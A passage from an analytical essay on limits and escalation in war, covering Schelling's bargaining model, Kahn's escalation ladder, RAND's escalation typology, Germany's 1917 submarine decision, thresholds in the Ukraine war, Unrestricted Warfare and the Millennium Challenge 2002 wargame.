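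This calculation assumes that the other side notices a breach immediately. If it takes one extra round to notice, the side that breaks the limit collects $g$ twice and its losses start a round later. At $d = 0.8$ it gains $6 + 4.8 = 10.8$ and loses only 6.4, so a limit that would deter an open breach does not deter a secret one. A government can also punish a breach that never happened. In August 1964 President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam after reports of a second attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, which almost certainly did not take place.

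The calculation also assumes that a broken limit is never restored. If the parties could restore it after three rounds, the loss from breaking it at $d = 0.8$ would be only about 3.9, and the limit would fail. For the loss to exceed 6, the breakdown has to last at least seven rounds. A limit is therefore more tempting to break if it can be repaired. Schelling thought that belligerents may respect a limit because they can't be sure of finding another in time to stop a conflict from widening. In Korea, the belligerents did return to a line near the 38th parallel, but only after three armies had crossed it and an enormous number of people had died.

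A known last round causes a different problem. In that round there are no later rounds to protect, so any positive $g$ is reason enough to break the limit. Both sides can foresee that the limit will end then whatever they do, so they have no reason to keep it in the round before, and the same reasoning works back to the first round. This argument requires both sides to know exactly when the contest ends. Governments seldom know that, but human or AI players in a simulated crisis with a stated deadline would.

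Germany in 1945 doesn't fit this argument well. By April its government had almost no future to consider, yet it did not use its stocks of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies lacked. One possible reason is that it feared retaliation by Allied bombers. Another is that the officers who would have had to carry out the order expected to outlive the regime.

Schelling suggests dividing a one-off bargain into many small ones. If two parties each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too, they can pay in instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. In strict logic, each still has a reason to cheat on the last instalment, and therefore on every earlier one, but so little depends on the last that they are more likely to trust each other.

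A limit that meets the condition can last, but the parties may not settle on it. If each side expects the other to break a limit, both will usually break it, and that outcome is stable too. Focal points help explain why the parties expect one limit to hold and not another.

### Contesting a rule without openly breaking it

A government may want the gain from breaking a limit without the harm of losing that limit. In the model, it tries to get some of $g$ while giving the other side a reason not to respond.

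Adversaries can limit a conflict by denying responsibility for their part in it. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew in combat from November 1950 until the armistice, in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. The Americans found out but also kept the secret until they declassified the relevant intelligence documents half a century later, according to Lawfare's review of Austin Carson's *Secret Wars*. Carson attributes this cooperation to a shared wish to control escalation. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* summarises his reasoning that secrecy spares both governments pressure from hawkish publics, and that the other side can take it as a sign that the intervention will stay limited. Carson had already used Korea to make this case in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), which treats secrecy as a way to create lasting limits.

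Schelling reported in *Arms and Influence* that some people in the 1960s believed organised combat between regular Soviet and American troops would inevitably mean general war. Yet Soviet and American pilots had already fought each other in Korea for more than two and a half years. The tacit limit that survived there applied to combat that either government would have to acknowledge.

China's leaders called the hundreds of thousands of soldiers they sent to Korea "volunteers". Few people can have believed this, but the label helped China and the United States avoid a declared war.

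A government can also dispute what a law means while claiming to follow it, as Kennedy did when he called his blockade of Cuba a quarantine. In the Korean War, the dispute was over the Geneva Convention of 1949, which required the release and repatriation of prisoners when hostilities ended. China and North Korea took this to mean all prisoners. The United States argued that a convention written to protect prisoners could not oblige it to send them home by force. Both readings were defensible, no court could decide between them, and the war went on for more than a year while the negotiators argued.

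A government can also take steps that are each too small to justify a response. Schelling observed that this works best when the other side has threatened a single large retaliation, because no one step seems to warrant it. The United States had kept to a clear limit in supporting the French in Indochina, supplying equipment but no troops, and it blurred that limit by sending "advisers". From 1961, American crews flew combat missions in South Vietnam with a South Vietnamese trainee on board so that Washington could describe the flights as training.

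An experiment by Schelling suggests why making a rule less clear can be effective. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without communicating, and most respondents chose $10 and $15, in proportion to their incomes. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most switched to an equal split, a cruder rule that the extra information did not obscure. Schelling noted in a footnote that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can multiply the definitions and add "noise". In a war this is risky, because the crudest rule left may be to have no limit at all.

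Sometimes the other side answers a breach with one of its own. Syrian artillery had often exchanged fire with Israeli military outposts, and Israel had replied from the ground. When the Syrians fired on civilians in late 1964, Israel responded with aircraft. In Isegoria's extracts, Schelling says he had heard that an important reason was that a serious departure from routine deserved one in return.

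### What the bargaining model leaves out

An essay in Military Strategy Magazine argues that Schelling reduced war to a series of rational decisions and left out passion, chance and the possibility that one side will accept any loss. It quotes his later remark that the United States had hoped to convince the Viet Cong that it could tolerate more pain than they could, "but they weren't rational". That remark is a poor defence of the theory, because the Viet Cong may simply have cared more about the outcome, in which case the American mistake was to misjudge their values. The essay also points out that governments make some strategic decisions without considering any particular opponent's choices.

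Its other main objection is that a limited war can contain issues on which neither side will bargain, such as the repatriation of prisoners in Korea. This is only partly convincing, since the parties settled the matter in 1953 by handing prisoners who refused to go home to a commission of neutral states. But the model does little to explain why this question, more than the others in dispute, held up peace for so long.

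Echevarria (2021), in *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion*, argues that parties can break tacit agreements without warning and that some of these agreements may never have existed. The United States might have held back from bombing China even if Communist aircraft had attacked Pusan, because it had other reasons for restraint, including its allies' objections and the risk of a wider war with the Soviet Union. To tell a tacit agreement from two separate decisions, one would have to see what one side does after the other breaks the limit, and this happened least often with the limits that held best. The evidence is stronger for the limit on gas, because Japan used gas in China, where it had little fear of retaliation.

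### Whether breaking the rules is a move in a larger game

Schelling would probably have resisted sharply separating games with rules from conflicts without them. He thought that the parties to a limited war bargain over how they fight as well as over the outcome. Breaking a rule is then another move in the bargaining, and the adversary learns more from it than from the same act where no rule existed. On this view, the ban on bombing beyond the Yalu was part of a larger game in which the United States could keep it, break it or threaten to break it. A designer could write down that larger game and train a system on it by self-play.

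This objection is right about limits that somebody has already identified, and it removes a good part of the contrast. The self-enforcement condition is itself a small game with fixed rules about when to break a rule. The Korean War also involved fewer unforeseen kinds of move than one might expect. American officials had considered Chinese intervention but misjudged it as unlikely, and a simulator built in 1950 could have included it. The war is strong evidence for premise 2, that the limits of serious conflict are contestable, but only weak evidence that nobody could have listed the moves.

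The remaining difference is that nothing settles what belongs in the larger game. Schelling had to settle it by assumption in his 1956 essay, where he excludes threats of action outside the game. He then describes two games, neither of which offers any opportunity for a threat. When the same two players face both at once, one of them can threaten to spoil the second in order to win the first. From the point of view of the first game, he says, the player might as well threaten to burn the other's house down. An analyst can always add such a threat to the model, but only after somebody has thought of it. Someone also has to choose the values of $g$ and $L$. A government has to decide for itself how much harm a broken limit would do, and its opponent may judge this quite differently.

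Self-play is also a weak way to find limits, because two copies of a program that train together can settle on any convention, including one that a human adversary would not recognise as a limit. Schelling thought poets might recognise focal points better than logicians, because so much depends on what the other party will find obvious.

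## How a conflict widens in intensity, scope and aims

In July 1914 Austria-Hungary went to war to punish Serbia, which it blamed for the murder of the heir to its throne. By 1918 more than twenty countries had joined, both sides had used poison gas, and the victors were deciding which empires would survive. Each time the war widened, the participants had to reassess what they stood to gain or lose, whereas in Go the board and the scoring stay the same throughout the game.

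Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold, meaning that at least one party sees it as a significant change. This definition follows *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and four colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Violence can increase without escalation. RAND's example is the American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping in the Second World War, which grew until it had wrecked Japan's economy, although no single step crossed a threshold. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima did cross one, even though RAND considers the firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier more destructive.

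### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, made the best-known attempt to set out the possible steps in advance. His ladder, published in *On Escalation* in 1965, has 44 rungs in seven groups. Five years earlier he had written as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable. *Prospect* links his change of mind to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which suggested that governments could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step.

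| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | A solemn declaration of resolve |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | A show of force |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | A large conventional war |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | A local nuclear attack, meant mainly as a warning |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | A strike on an empty desert in the enemy's homeland |
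| 32–38 | Military central wars | An attack on the enemy's nuclear forces that tries to spare its cities |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | "Spasm" war, with indiscriminate attacks on cities and bases |

Kahn called the ladder a "scenario generator", according to Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, which reproduces his notes on the rungs. A planner could take a dispute, pick a rung, and ask how the two sides might get there and what they would do next. Kahn also compared the ladder to a lift in a department store with seven floors, each with several options of roughly similar weight. People in a lift can skip floors and come back down.

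Herman Kahn didn't intend his escalation ladder as a prediction, and he warned against using it as a rigid template for every crisis (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022). His notes show that the order of the rungs depended on the circumstances and the year. He put breaking off diplomatic relations on rung 10, but thought that in some circumstances a break with Moscow would merely look foolish. He put limited attacks on the enemy's population on rung 29, but admitted that in the mid-1960s they probably belonged much higher. They would move down only if both sides became confident that neither would risk an all-out war.

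Kahn also meant the ladder to change how people thought. He used to ask audiences what the president would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York. In a Hudson Institute collection of his writings, he reports that audiences around 1960 overwhelmingly expected a massive response without further communication, while those of 1965 expected the president to pick up the hotline to Moscow. This was his impression from lecturing, not a survey finding, but if he was right, discussing intermediate steps had helped people see them as options.

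Kahn was more confident about thinking of thresholds than about repairing them. He wrote that each side should normally want to preserve existing thresholds, because there is no legislature to make new rules and governments can seldom restore a custom they have shattered. He also observed that ending a quarrel usually takes both sides, even though one can start it alone. Restraint can also serve a hostile aim. After defeating France in 1940, Hitler avoided provoking Britain because he hoped to weaken its will to fight on.

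A common criticism, which Arms Control Wonk (2009) repeats, is that writing of this kind relied on rational choice, which might be scarce after someone had used a nuclear weapon. RAND objects instead to the ladder metaphor, because climbing takes effort, whereas governments can slip into a wider war without meaning to. It prefers the image of crossing a steep mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom. Kahn's ladder does include the accidental or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, but only at rung 15, while in practice an accident can happen at any stage.

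### Three directions and three mechanisms

RAND replaces the single escalation ladder with three directions of escalation. Vertical escalation makes a conflict more intense, through new weapons or new kinds of target. Horizontal escalation extends it to new places. Political escalation means adopting more extreme aims or loosening restraints on conduct, such as those that protect civilians.

A conflict can widen in intensity, scope or aims through three mechanisms. In deliberate escalation, a party knowingly crosses a threshold and expects to benefit. In inadvertent escalation, a party acts on purpose but doesn't realise that the other side will see the act as crossing a threshold. In accidental escalation, nobody in charge intended the act.

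| | Deliberate | Inadvertent | Accidental |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical | Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War to break the deadlock in the trenches | NATO fired cruise missiles in Bosnia in 1995 for practical reasons, and Serb leaders saw a major escalation | German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night |
| Horizontal | Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991 to widen the war over Kuwait | Germany's mobilisation plan of 1914 sent troops into Belgium, which brought in Britain while German diplomats were trying to keep it out | A missile, probably from Ukraine's air defences, killed two people in Poland in 2022; NATO treated it as an accident |
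| Political | The Allies demanded unconditional surrender in 1943 | President Biden said in 2022 that Vladimir Putin could not remain in power, and his staff had to deny that this was a new aim | American guards abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, which increased hostility to the occupation |

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. A naval blockade during a regional war could count as escalation in intensity, scope and aims at once. RAND treats Abu Ghraib as accidental escalation because national leaders had not intended it. That seems generous, since senior officials had approved harsh interrogation methods.

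In practice, the mechanisms matter more than the directions because each mechanism calls for a different remedy. A threat can deter deliberate escalation, but it can't deter a government that doesn't know it is about to escalate. That government needs to learn where the threshold is. Training, clear orders and reliable equipment help prevent accidents. One remedy can also undermine another. Measures that deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely, and efforts to reassure an opponent may persuade it that it can escalate safely.

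### How the other side counts the steps

In Bosnia, NATO's planners chose cruise missiles because they suited the target, an air-defence site. Whether this was an escalation depended on how Serb leaders interpreted it. Allies can also disagree about what counts as escalation. Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth aircraft during the conflict because it thought their arrival would be highly escalatory. American commanders, who were already dropping similar bombs from ordinary fighters, saw little difference.

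*Back to the Brink* (Sweijs, Usanov and Rutten, 2016) defines escalation as behaviour by a state that at least one other state considers to have crossed a threshold. RAND's definition also covers a step that only the acting side regards as significant. Including such steps is reasonable because a government that thinks it has crossed a line may behave differently afterwards, but the opponent's response depends on what the opponent thinks happened.

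A conflict can escalate even when each side believes it is only matching the other, because the two sides may weigh the same actions differently. Suppose that each side can escalate by using heavier weapons or by widening the area of the fighting. The first side minds a step in weapons three times as much as a step in area, and the second side minds a step in area three times as much as a step in weapons. The second side takes one step in weapons, which it counts as 1 and the first side counts as 3. To reply in exact proportion, the first side takes three steps in area, which it counts as 3 and the second side counts as 9. The second side then replies with nine steps in weapons, which the first side counts as 27.

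If the first side had replied with one step in weapons, both would have considered the exchange even, which is an advantage of replying in kind. According to RAND, when the Allies answered German gas with gas, neither side saw the reply as a significant further escalation. A reply can also be too weak when the two sides have different priorities. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered answering a Soviet attack on Western Europe by attacking Soviet interests elsewhere, such as Cuba. The idea failed because victory in Europe might have mattered far more to Moscow than Cuba.

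Good intelligence would help both sides, but sometimes leaders have no settled view for the other side to discover. RAND doubted that American leaders themselves knew how they would respond if someone deliberately destroyed American satellites.

The American political scientist Richard Smoke included this uncertainty in his account of escalation. In *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977), he described escalation as crossing one of a war's conspicuous limits without being able to know the full consequences, including whether the action and the opponent's reaction will together create a situation that tempts someone to cross further limits. His cases ranged from the Seven Years' War to the Spanish Civil War, so the difficulty is much older than nuclear weapons. It also limits what a government can achieve by studying its opponent's present thresholds, because the opponent will make its next decision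 in a situation the government has helped to change.

### Why the losing side wants an audience

Some of the most important steps in a conflict change who takes part. E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a conflict depends on how far the audience becomes involved. The side losing a private fight therefore has reason to bring in bystanders, and the winning side has reason to keep them out. Schattschneider was writing about domestic politics, but the same reasoning applies to war.

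Suppose six people are in a dispute with four, and ten others are watching. If the others stay out, the six have the advantage. If all ten join and seven of them side with the four, the weaker side grows to eleven against nine. If the ten split evenly, the weaker side is still behind, with nine against eleven. Widening the conflict therefore helps the weaker side only if enough newcomers join it, and the weaker side can't decide for them.

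Iraq's missile attacks on Israel in 1991 fit this pattern. Iraq was losing to a coalition that included Arab states. Morgan (2012) writes in *Dancing with the Bear* that the attacks threatened to broaden the war and split the coalition. Israel stayed out, and the plan failed. Insurgents and terrorists often use a related method, in which they try to provoke a stronger enemy into overreacting in the hope of winning sympathy and recruits.

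### Germany's calculation of 1917

Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917 is a good test of how well a government can predict the consequences of escalation, because the German estimates survive and historians can compare them with what happened.

The customary rules required a warship to stop an unarmed merchant ship, search it, and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. Gay (2026), in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, explains why these rules were poorly suited to submarines. A surfaced submarine was vulnerable to gunfire and ramming, and Britain increased the danger by sending out armed ships disguised as merchant ships. Germany also believed that Britain's own blockade broke international law. But attacks without warning had already killed hundreds of Americans, and Germany had promised restraint after several crises with Washington.

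On 22 December 1916 the head of the German naval staff, Holtzendorff (1916), wrote to the army's commander, Paul von Hindenburg, to argue for dropping these limits. His reasoning went as follows:

1. About 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, including some 3 million tons of neutral ships.
2. Submarines that attacked without warning would sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months.
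3. Fear would keep at least two fifths of the neutral ships away, which would remove another 1.2 million tons.
4. British sea trade would therefore fall by about 39%:

$$\frac{3.0 + 1.2}{10.75} = \frac{4.2}{10.75} \approx 0.39$$

5. Britain could not bear such a loss, and would ask for peace within five months, before 1 August 1917.

(One translation, *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, has trade falling *to* 39%, which doesn't fit his figures.)

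Holtzendorff knew the campaign might bring the United States into the war. He wrote that Germany should try to avoid this, but that fear of it should not stop Germany from using a weapon that promised victory. RAND says Germany meant the campaign to gain a decisive advantage without provoking counter-escalation, but Holtzendorff's memorandum shows he had accepted the risk. He expected too few American troops to arrive in time to matter. Hindenburg was blunter, telling a meeting on 8 January that "the situation cannot get any worse." The Kaiser and his advisers approved the plan the next day.

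In *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, Herwig compares the forecasts with the results. He gives the full naval estimate as 600,000 tons a month for four months, then 500,000 a month as the number of ships at sea declined.

| | German estimate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average monthly sinkings, first four months | 600,000 tons | 629,862 tons |
| Average monthly sinkings, next two months | 500,000 tons | 506,069 tons |
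| American troops | Too few to matter in time | 225,000 in France by the end of 1917, half a million at the front by summer 1918 |
| Convoys | An easy target for submarines | 393 ships lost out of 95,000 that sailed in convoy |
| Britain | Asks for peace before August 1917 | Fights on and is on the winning side in 1918 |

Over six months the submarines sank about 3.53 million tons of shipping, slightly more than the forecast of 3.4 million, with an average of only 32 boats on patrol at a time. In April the head of the Royal Navy, John Jellicoe, told an American admiral that Germany would win unless the losses stopped, and that he could see no way to stop them.

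Holtzendorff's mistake was in step 5, where he treated Britain's need for shipping as fixed. The daily grain supply took only four ships, as Herwig points out, so the government could protect it by giving grain priority over other cargoes. Bakers stretched wheat with other flours, which saved about 13 weeks' supply, and county officials made farmers plough up grassland. Britain also introduced rationing, though Holtzendorff had claimed it lacked the authority and discipline to do so. By adjusting production and consumption at home, Britain eventually freed 6.7 million tons of shipping, nearly twice what the submarines had sunk in those first six months.

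Convoys reduced the losses themselves. Thirty ships sailing together are not much easier to find than one, so grouping ships leaves most of the ocean empty, and a submarine that finds a target also finds its escort. Holtzendorff had considered convoys and dismissed them. The Royal Navy made a similar mistake, and the government ordered convoys over its objections.

The United States broke off relations on 3 February and declared war on 6 April. Germany had meanwhile tried to draw in Mexico by offering it an alliance if the United States entered the war. British codebreakers intercepted the offer and passed it to Washington, helping Britain gain a much stronger ally. Holtzendorff was right that American troops would be slow to arrive, but that helped Germany only if Britain gave in first. He had also expected German crews to disable most of their ships in American ports for the critical first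 months. The US Navy later took nearly a million soldiers to France, almost half of them in 18 seized German ships.

The aims of the war widened too. Germany's dispute with the United States began over the rights of neutral ships and turned into one over who should govern Germany. In January 1917 President Wilson called for a "peace without victory", but by October 1918 he was making it clear that Germany would get better terms if it removed its military rulers and the Kaiser.

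Herwig observes that even the plan's opponents in Berlin argued mostly about the navy's statistics. Once everyone had accepted tonnage as the measure of success, they debated how many ships Germany could sink rather than how Britain would respond.

Unrestricted submarine warfare helped bring the United States into the First World War, but it did not have a similar effect in the Second. The US Navy ordered it against Japan within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when there was no powerful neutral for the policy to bring in.

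### Thresholds in the war in Ukraine

Ten years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Morgan considered how NATO could keep a conflict with Russia limited. He proposed that each side clarify its stakes and thresholds, and that Western leaders seek a victory that left room for compromise and did not threaten the survival of the Russian state or its leaders. The war that began in 2022 was between Russia and Ukraine, with NATO governments supplying Ukraine. This arrangement made thresholds harder to manage, because the government that supplied a weapon often did not decide where to fire it.

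One easily recognised limit was that NATO forces did not fight Russian forces. In 2022 some Americans proposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine as a humanitarian measure. To enforce it, NATO pilots would have had to be ready to shoot down Russian aircraft. NATO leaders rejected the proposal, and The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* reports the objection that supporters of the zone underestimated how hard it would be to control escalation once aircraft came under fire.

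Western limits on arming Ukraine loosened gradually. In May 2022 Biden said the United States would not send Ukraine rocket systems that could strike into Russia. Over the next two years Western governments sent longer-range missiles, modern tanks and F-16 fighters, and in November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles at targets inside Russia. Russia published a looser doctrine for using nuclear weapons and fired a new type of medium-range missile, conventionally armed, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. By then North Korean soldiers were fighting on Russia's side.

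Russia also tried to create a threshold by decree. In September 2022 it declared four partly occupied Ukrainian regions to be Russian territory, and Putin said that Russia would defend its land with all the means it had. Six weeks later Ukrainian troops entered the city of Kherson, which was now Russian under Russian law, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Ukraine had never accepted the new border, and Russia's response suggested that it did not treat that border quite like the old one.

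In August 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, crossed Russia's recognised border and held part of the Kursk region for months, while the fighting stayed conventional. Herman Kahn had placed attacks on the homeland above the first deliberate uses of nuclear weapons on his escalation ladder. He designed the ladder for two superpowers, so the comparison is inexact. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to attack the bases of Russian long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Some of the bases were thousands of kilometres from the front. During the Cold War, the political scientist Barry Posen had warned that conventional attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces could lead to inadvertent nuclear escalation. Russia responded to the drone attack with more conventional bombardment.

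The record does not show that the nuclear threats were bluffs or that the West could have moved faster. Gradual supply may itself have kept each step small enough for Russia to tolerate, and nobody knows how Russia would have reacted if the West had supplied everything at once. The record also covers only the steps that governments dared to take, so it provides little evidence about how Russia would have responded to a no-fly zone or to a Ukrainian advance that threatened to bring down the Russian government.

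The mechanism can be as hard to identify as the threshold. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia denied aiming at targets in Poland, while Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate. Asking Russia to control its drones better was the sensible response if the incursion was an accident, but such a mild response might have invited another incursion if this one was a test.

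### What a ladder can hold

Some of these moves could have been listed in advance, and Kahn's ladder includes more of them than its critics sometimes suggest. Rung 13 is opening a second theatre, the standard example of horizontal escalation. Rung 8 covers harassment through covert or unattributed channels, which is broad enough to include cyberattacks that Kahn could not have described in 1965. Germans had been debating the submarine decision of 1917 for two years, so it was not a surprise move.

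This breadth makes some moves hard to compare. An hour before the invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used, and cut the remote link to thousands of German wind turbines. An analyst can put this attack on rung 8, but that doesn't help to decide whether disrupting equipment in a NATO country is more or less serious than a troop mobilisation on rung 6. A ladder has to rank every pair of moves. RAND doubts that there is a general answer to whether bombing a city with ordinary explosives is a bigger step than using gas on a military target.

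Sweijs and colleagues describe horizontal escalation as a sideways move off the escalation ladder, into another place or another domain such as cyberspace. A second front is easy to recognize because both sides already know what a front is. Russia's annexations were harder to place on any ladder because they moved a threshold by changing what counted as an attack on the homeland, at least in Russian law. A change of aims has a similar effect, since a government that thinks its own survival is at stake may accept steps it would have considered absurd a month earlier.

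The strategy scholar Kenneth Payne gave language models in a simulated nuclear crisis a ladder of escalation steps to choose from, but wargames with human players have sometimes surprised the people who ran them. Morgan recounts that from the late 1990s a growing number of Pentagon wargames ended in uncontrolled escalation, although their scenarios involved only limited American intervention against much weaker opponents. Analysts at first blamed overaggressive players on the opposing team, or the futuristic weapons in some scenarios, but the escalation recurred with different players and scenarios. RAND's historical cases suggest one possible reason. A strong side often expects escalation dominance, meaning that it can escalate in ways that hurt its opponent while the opponent has no useful reply, but the weaker side usually looks for a different way to escalate.

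Holtzendorff's worst errors concerned convoys and rationing, which he had considered and judged wouldn't work. A longer list of possible moves would not have prevented those errors, but it might have included one he overlooked. His calculation covered ships, harvests and imports, but made no allowance for Britain ploughing up millions of acres of grassland to grow crops.

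## Moves the other side has not modelled

Some belligerents deliberately look for moves that the other side has left out of its plans, although Britain's aim in ploughing up its grassland was not to surprise Holtzendorff.

### Unlimited measures for limited objectives

*Unrestricted Warfare* (Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, 1999) turned this search into a theory. Qiao and Wang, both senior colonels in the Chinese air force, wrote about how a country with weaker armed forces could resist the United States. They thought war after 1991 would use every means, armed and unarmed, to "compel the enemy to accept one's interests". They asked whether a single hacker's attack counts as a hostile act, and whether wrecking an economy with financial instruments counts as a battle.

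In one scenario in the book, an attacker secretly gathers capital and sets off a financial crisis in the enemy's country. Hackers and viruses already in place then shut down its electricity, traffic control, banking, telephones and media. Riots follow, and the attacker's army applies pressure in stages until the enemy signs a humiliating peace. The book also treats law as a weapon, since a country that writes regulations early can make them favour itself.

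Each of these steps was familiar in 1999, but combining them creates surprise because different people guard against each one. A central bank watches for a run on the currency and a grid operator for power cuts, and they may not realise that both problems are part of the same attack. A commentary from RSIS (2002), a research school in Singapore, sorts the book's combinations by the boundary they cross: between states and other organisations, military and civilian domains, kinds of means, or levels of war, as when a single truck bomb has strategic effects.

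The book names two dozen kinds of warfare, from nuclear to ideological. A planner who can use one or more of them has $2^{24}-1$ combinations, or nearly 17 million, before considering order and timing. A defender can't prepare for every combination, but they form a closed set, like the positions in Go, because a computer could list them all. The list would leave out any combination that includes a kind of warfare the book doesn't name.

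Two of Qiao and Wang's eight principles for fighting this way form a pair. The principle of limited objectives requires a government to aim for less than its means can achieve. Their main example of breaking it is General MacArthur's advance through North Korea in 1950. The principle of unlimited measures allows a government to choose any means, but only to reach the limited objective. They describe nuclear weapons as "absolute measures" that people set aside because using them could serve no objective.

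Their historical examples are weaker than the principles. They present General Sherman's 1864 march through Georgia as unlimited measures in pursuit of a limited objective, but the Union wanted to abolish the enemy's government, which is an unlimited objective. They blame Egypt's failure in the 1973 war on limited measures, but Egypt recovered all of Sinai by treaty within nine years, and its limited war had helped bring about the negotiations.

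The pairing also has a practical problem because an opponent can observe the measures but has to guess the objective. A government whose banks, power stations and army all come under attack in one week has little reason to believe that the attacker wants only a small concession. Schelling's limits worked because the other side could recognise them, but it can't recognise a limit that exists only in the attacker's intentions.

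### The title and the book's standing in China

The Chinese title, *Chaoxianzhan*, means roughly "warfare beyond limits". The English title comes from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), which translated foreign publications for the US government. The same translators used "beyond limits" in the chapter on principles. "Unrestricted" suggests that anything goes, whereas "beyond limits" suggests crossing the boundaries between military and civilian means. The second reading fits the text better, since the book sets out principles that a commander should break only in exceptional situations. However, Qiao told a Chinese newspaper that the first rule was that there are no rules, which counts against this reading.

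A Panamanian publisher later brought out an English edition, whose cover showed the World Trade Center on fire, and added the subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*. Small Wars Journal's *Peaceful Rise through Unrestricted Warfare* (2010) rejects that subtitle because the book's authors wanted limited ends, but it also warns against dismissing the book as an intellectual exercise. U.S. Embassy Beijing's summary series, *PLA Colonels on "Unrestricted Warfare"*, concludes that the book is very abstract and contains no concrete prescriptions for strategy, tactics or reorganising the Chinese military.

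The book's standing in official doctrine is doubtful. An army publishing house issued it and the Communist Youth League's newspaper praised it, so the FBIS editor inferred that at least some military leaders approved of it. But the publisher specialised in literature and the arts, and permission to publish a book doesn't amount to adopting its ideas as doctrine. In 2003 the Chinese military did adopt "three warfares", covering public opinion, psychology and law, in its regulations on political work. These overlap with the book, but that doesn't show that the book inspired them.

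### Millennium Challenge 2002

Three years after the book appeared, US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran a wargame called Millennium Challenge. It took place in July and August 2002, cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 service members, some in live manoeuvres and others in linked computer simulations. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes a game set in 2007, in which a Blue team of 350 people under General B. B. Bell played the United States. A Red team of 90 under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played a weaker Gulf state resembling Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, promised free play beforehand and said that Red could win.

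Van Riper explained his opening move in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. The United States had publicly adopted a policy of pre-emption, and Blue already had a fleet in the Gulf and had issued demands with a deadline of 27 July. Red tried twice to open talks and failed both times. On 26 July Red rehearsed an air attack with about two thirds of the aircraft it intended to use, and Blue did not react. Van Riper concluded that he had to strike first.

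Van Riper kept the preparations off the radio. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. Red then fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Blue's missile defences and, by Zenko's count, sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper said the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

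The control group that ran the game, however, ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper's report, the group started from the smallest fleet Blue could continue with. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had assessed much heavier losses. He later learned that the simulation had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. When he removed every hit by those missiles, only one ship, a cruiser, came off his list of losses.

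Modelling errors favoured Blue as well. It fired 117 missile interceptors, though Van Riper reckoned it could have had at most 50 of those types. The sceptical blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out that small boats are easy to destroy and treats the episode mainly as evidence of a general's ego, although its author later acknowledged that this might be unfair. The exact number of sinkings is not very reliable.

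Someone on the Blue side seems to have thought of the attack beforehand. A Blue intelligence summary of 15 July noted that Red was training to hit a valuable American ship with missiles from sea and air at almost the same time, but Blue did not act on it. The simulation also contained Red's weapons, because Red's staff had to justify each capability in advance.

### The restart and the moves Red could not make

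The command had live troops waiting to carry out a landing, and they were available for only 36 hours. Kernan said he had little choice, and had the control group refloat the simulated ships. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, reports that all but four returned to service. Blue had learned from the first attack and fought off the later ones. The control group also restricted what Red could do:

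| What Red wanted to do | Ruling | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack at night | Refused from the start; from 29 July Blue could start night fighting and Red still could not | Too few staff to run the game around the clock |
| Have terrorists shoot down an aircraft bringing Blue's forces to the region | Refused | The computer handling the deployment was short of memory, and nobody could interrupt its run |
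| Use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland | Refused on 29 July | It did not suit the character of Red's commander |
| Use chemical weapons, on a second request | Refused on 1 August | Blue's response would have involved information too secret for the exercise |
| Defend all four disputed islands | Red had to surrender two of them | Blue could not gather enough troops to attack all four |

The organisers also barred Red from firing on the transport aircraft in the landing and told it to expose its air defences. These rule changes were imposed from outside the contest. They also show how a simulation can exclude a move that everyone understands, since Red's staff could easily imagine an attack on a transport plane but the computer couldn't process one.

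Van Riper stepped down as commander after six days and stayed on as an adviser. When Blue's sensors failed to find the fictional Red commander, the organisers wrote his location into the script each day until Blue killed him on 9 August.

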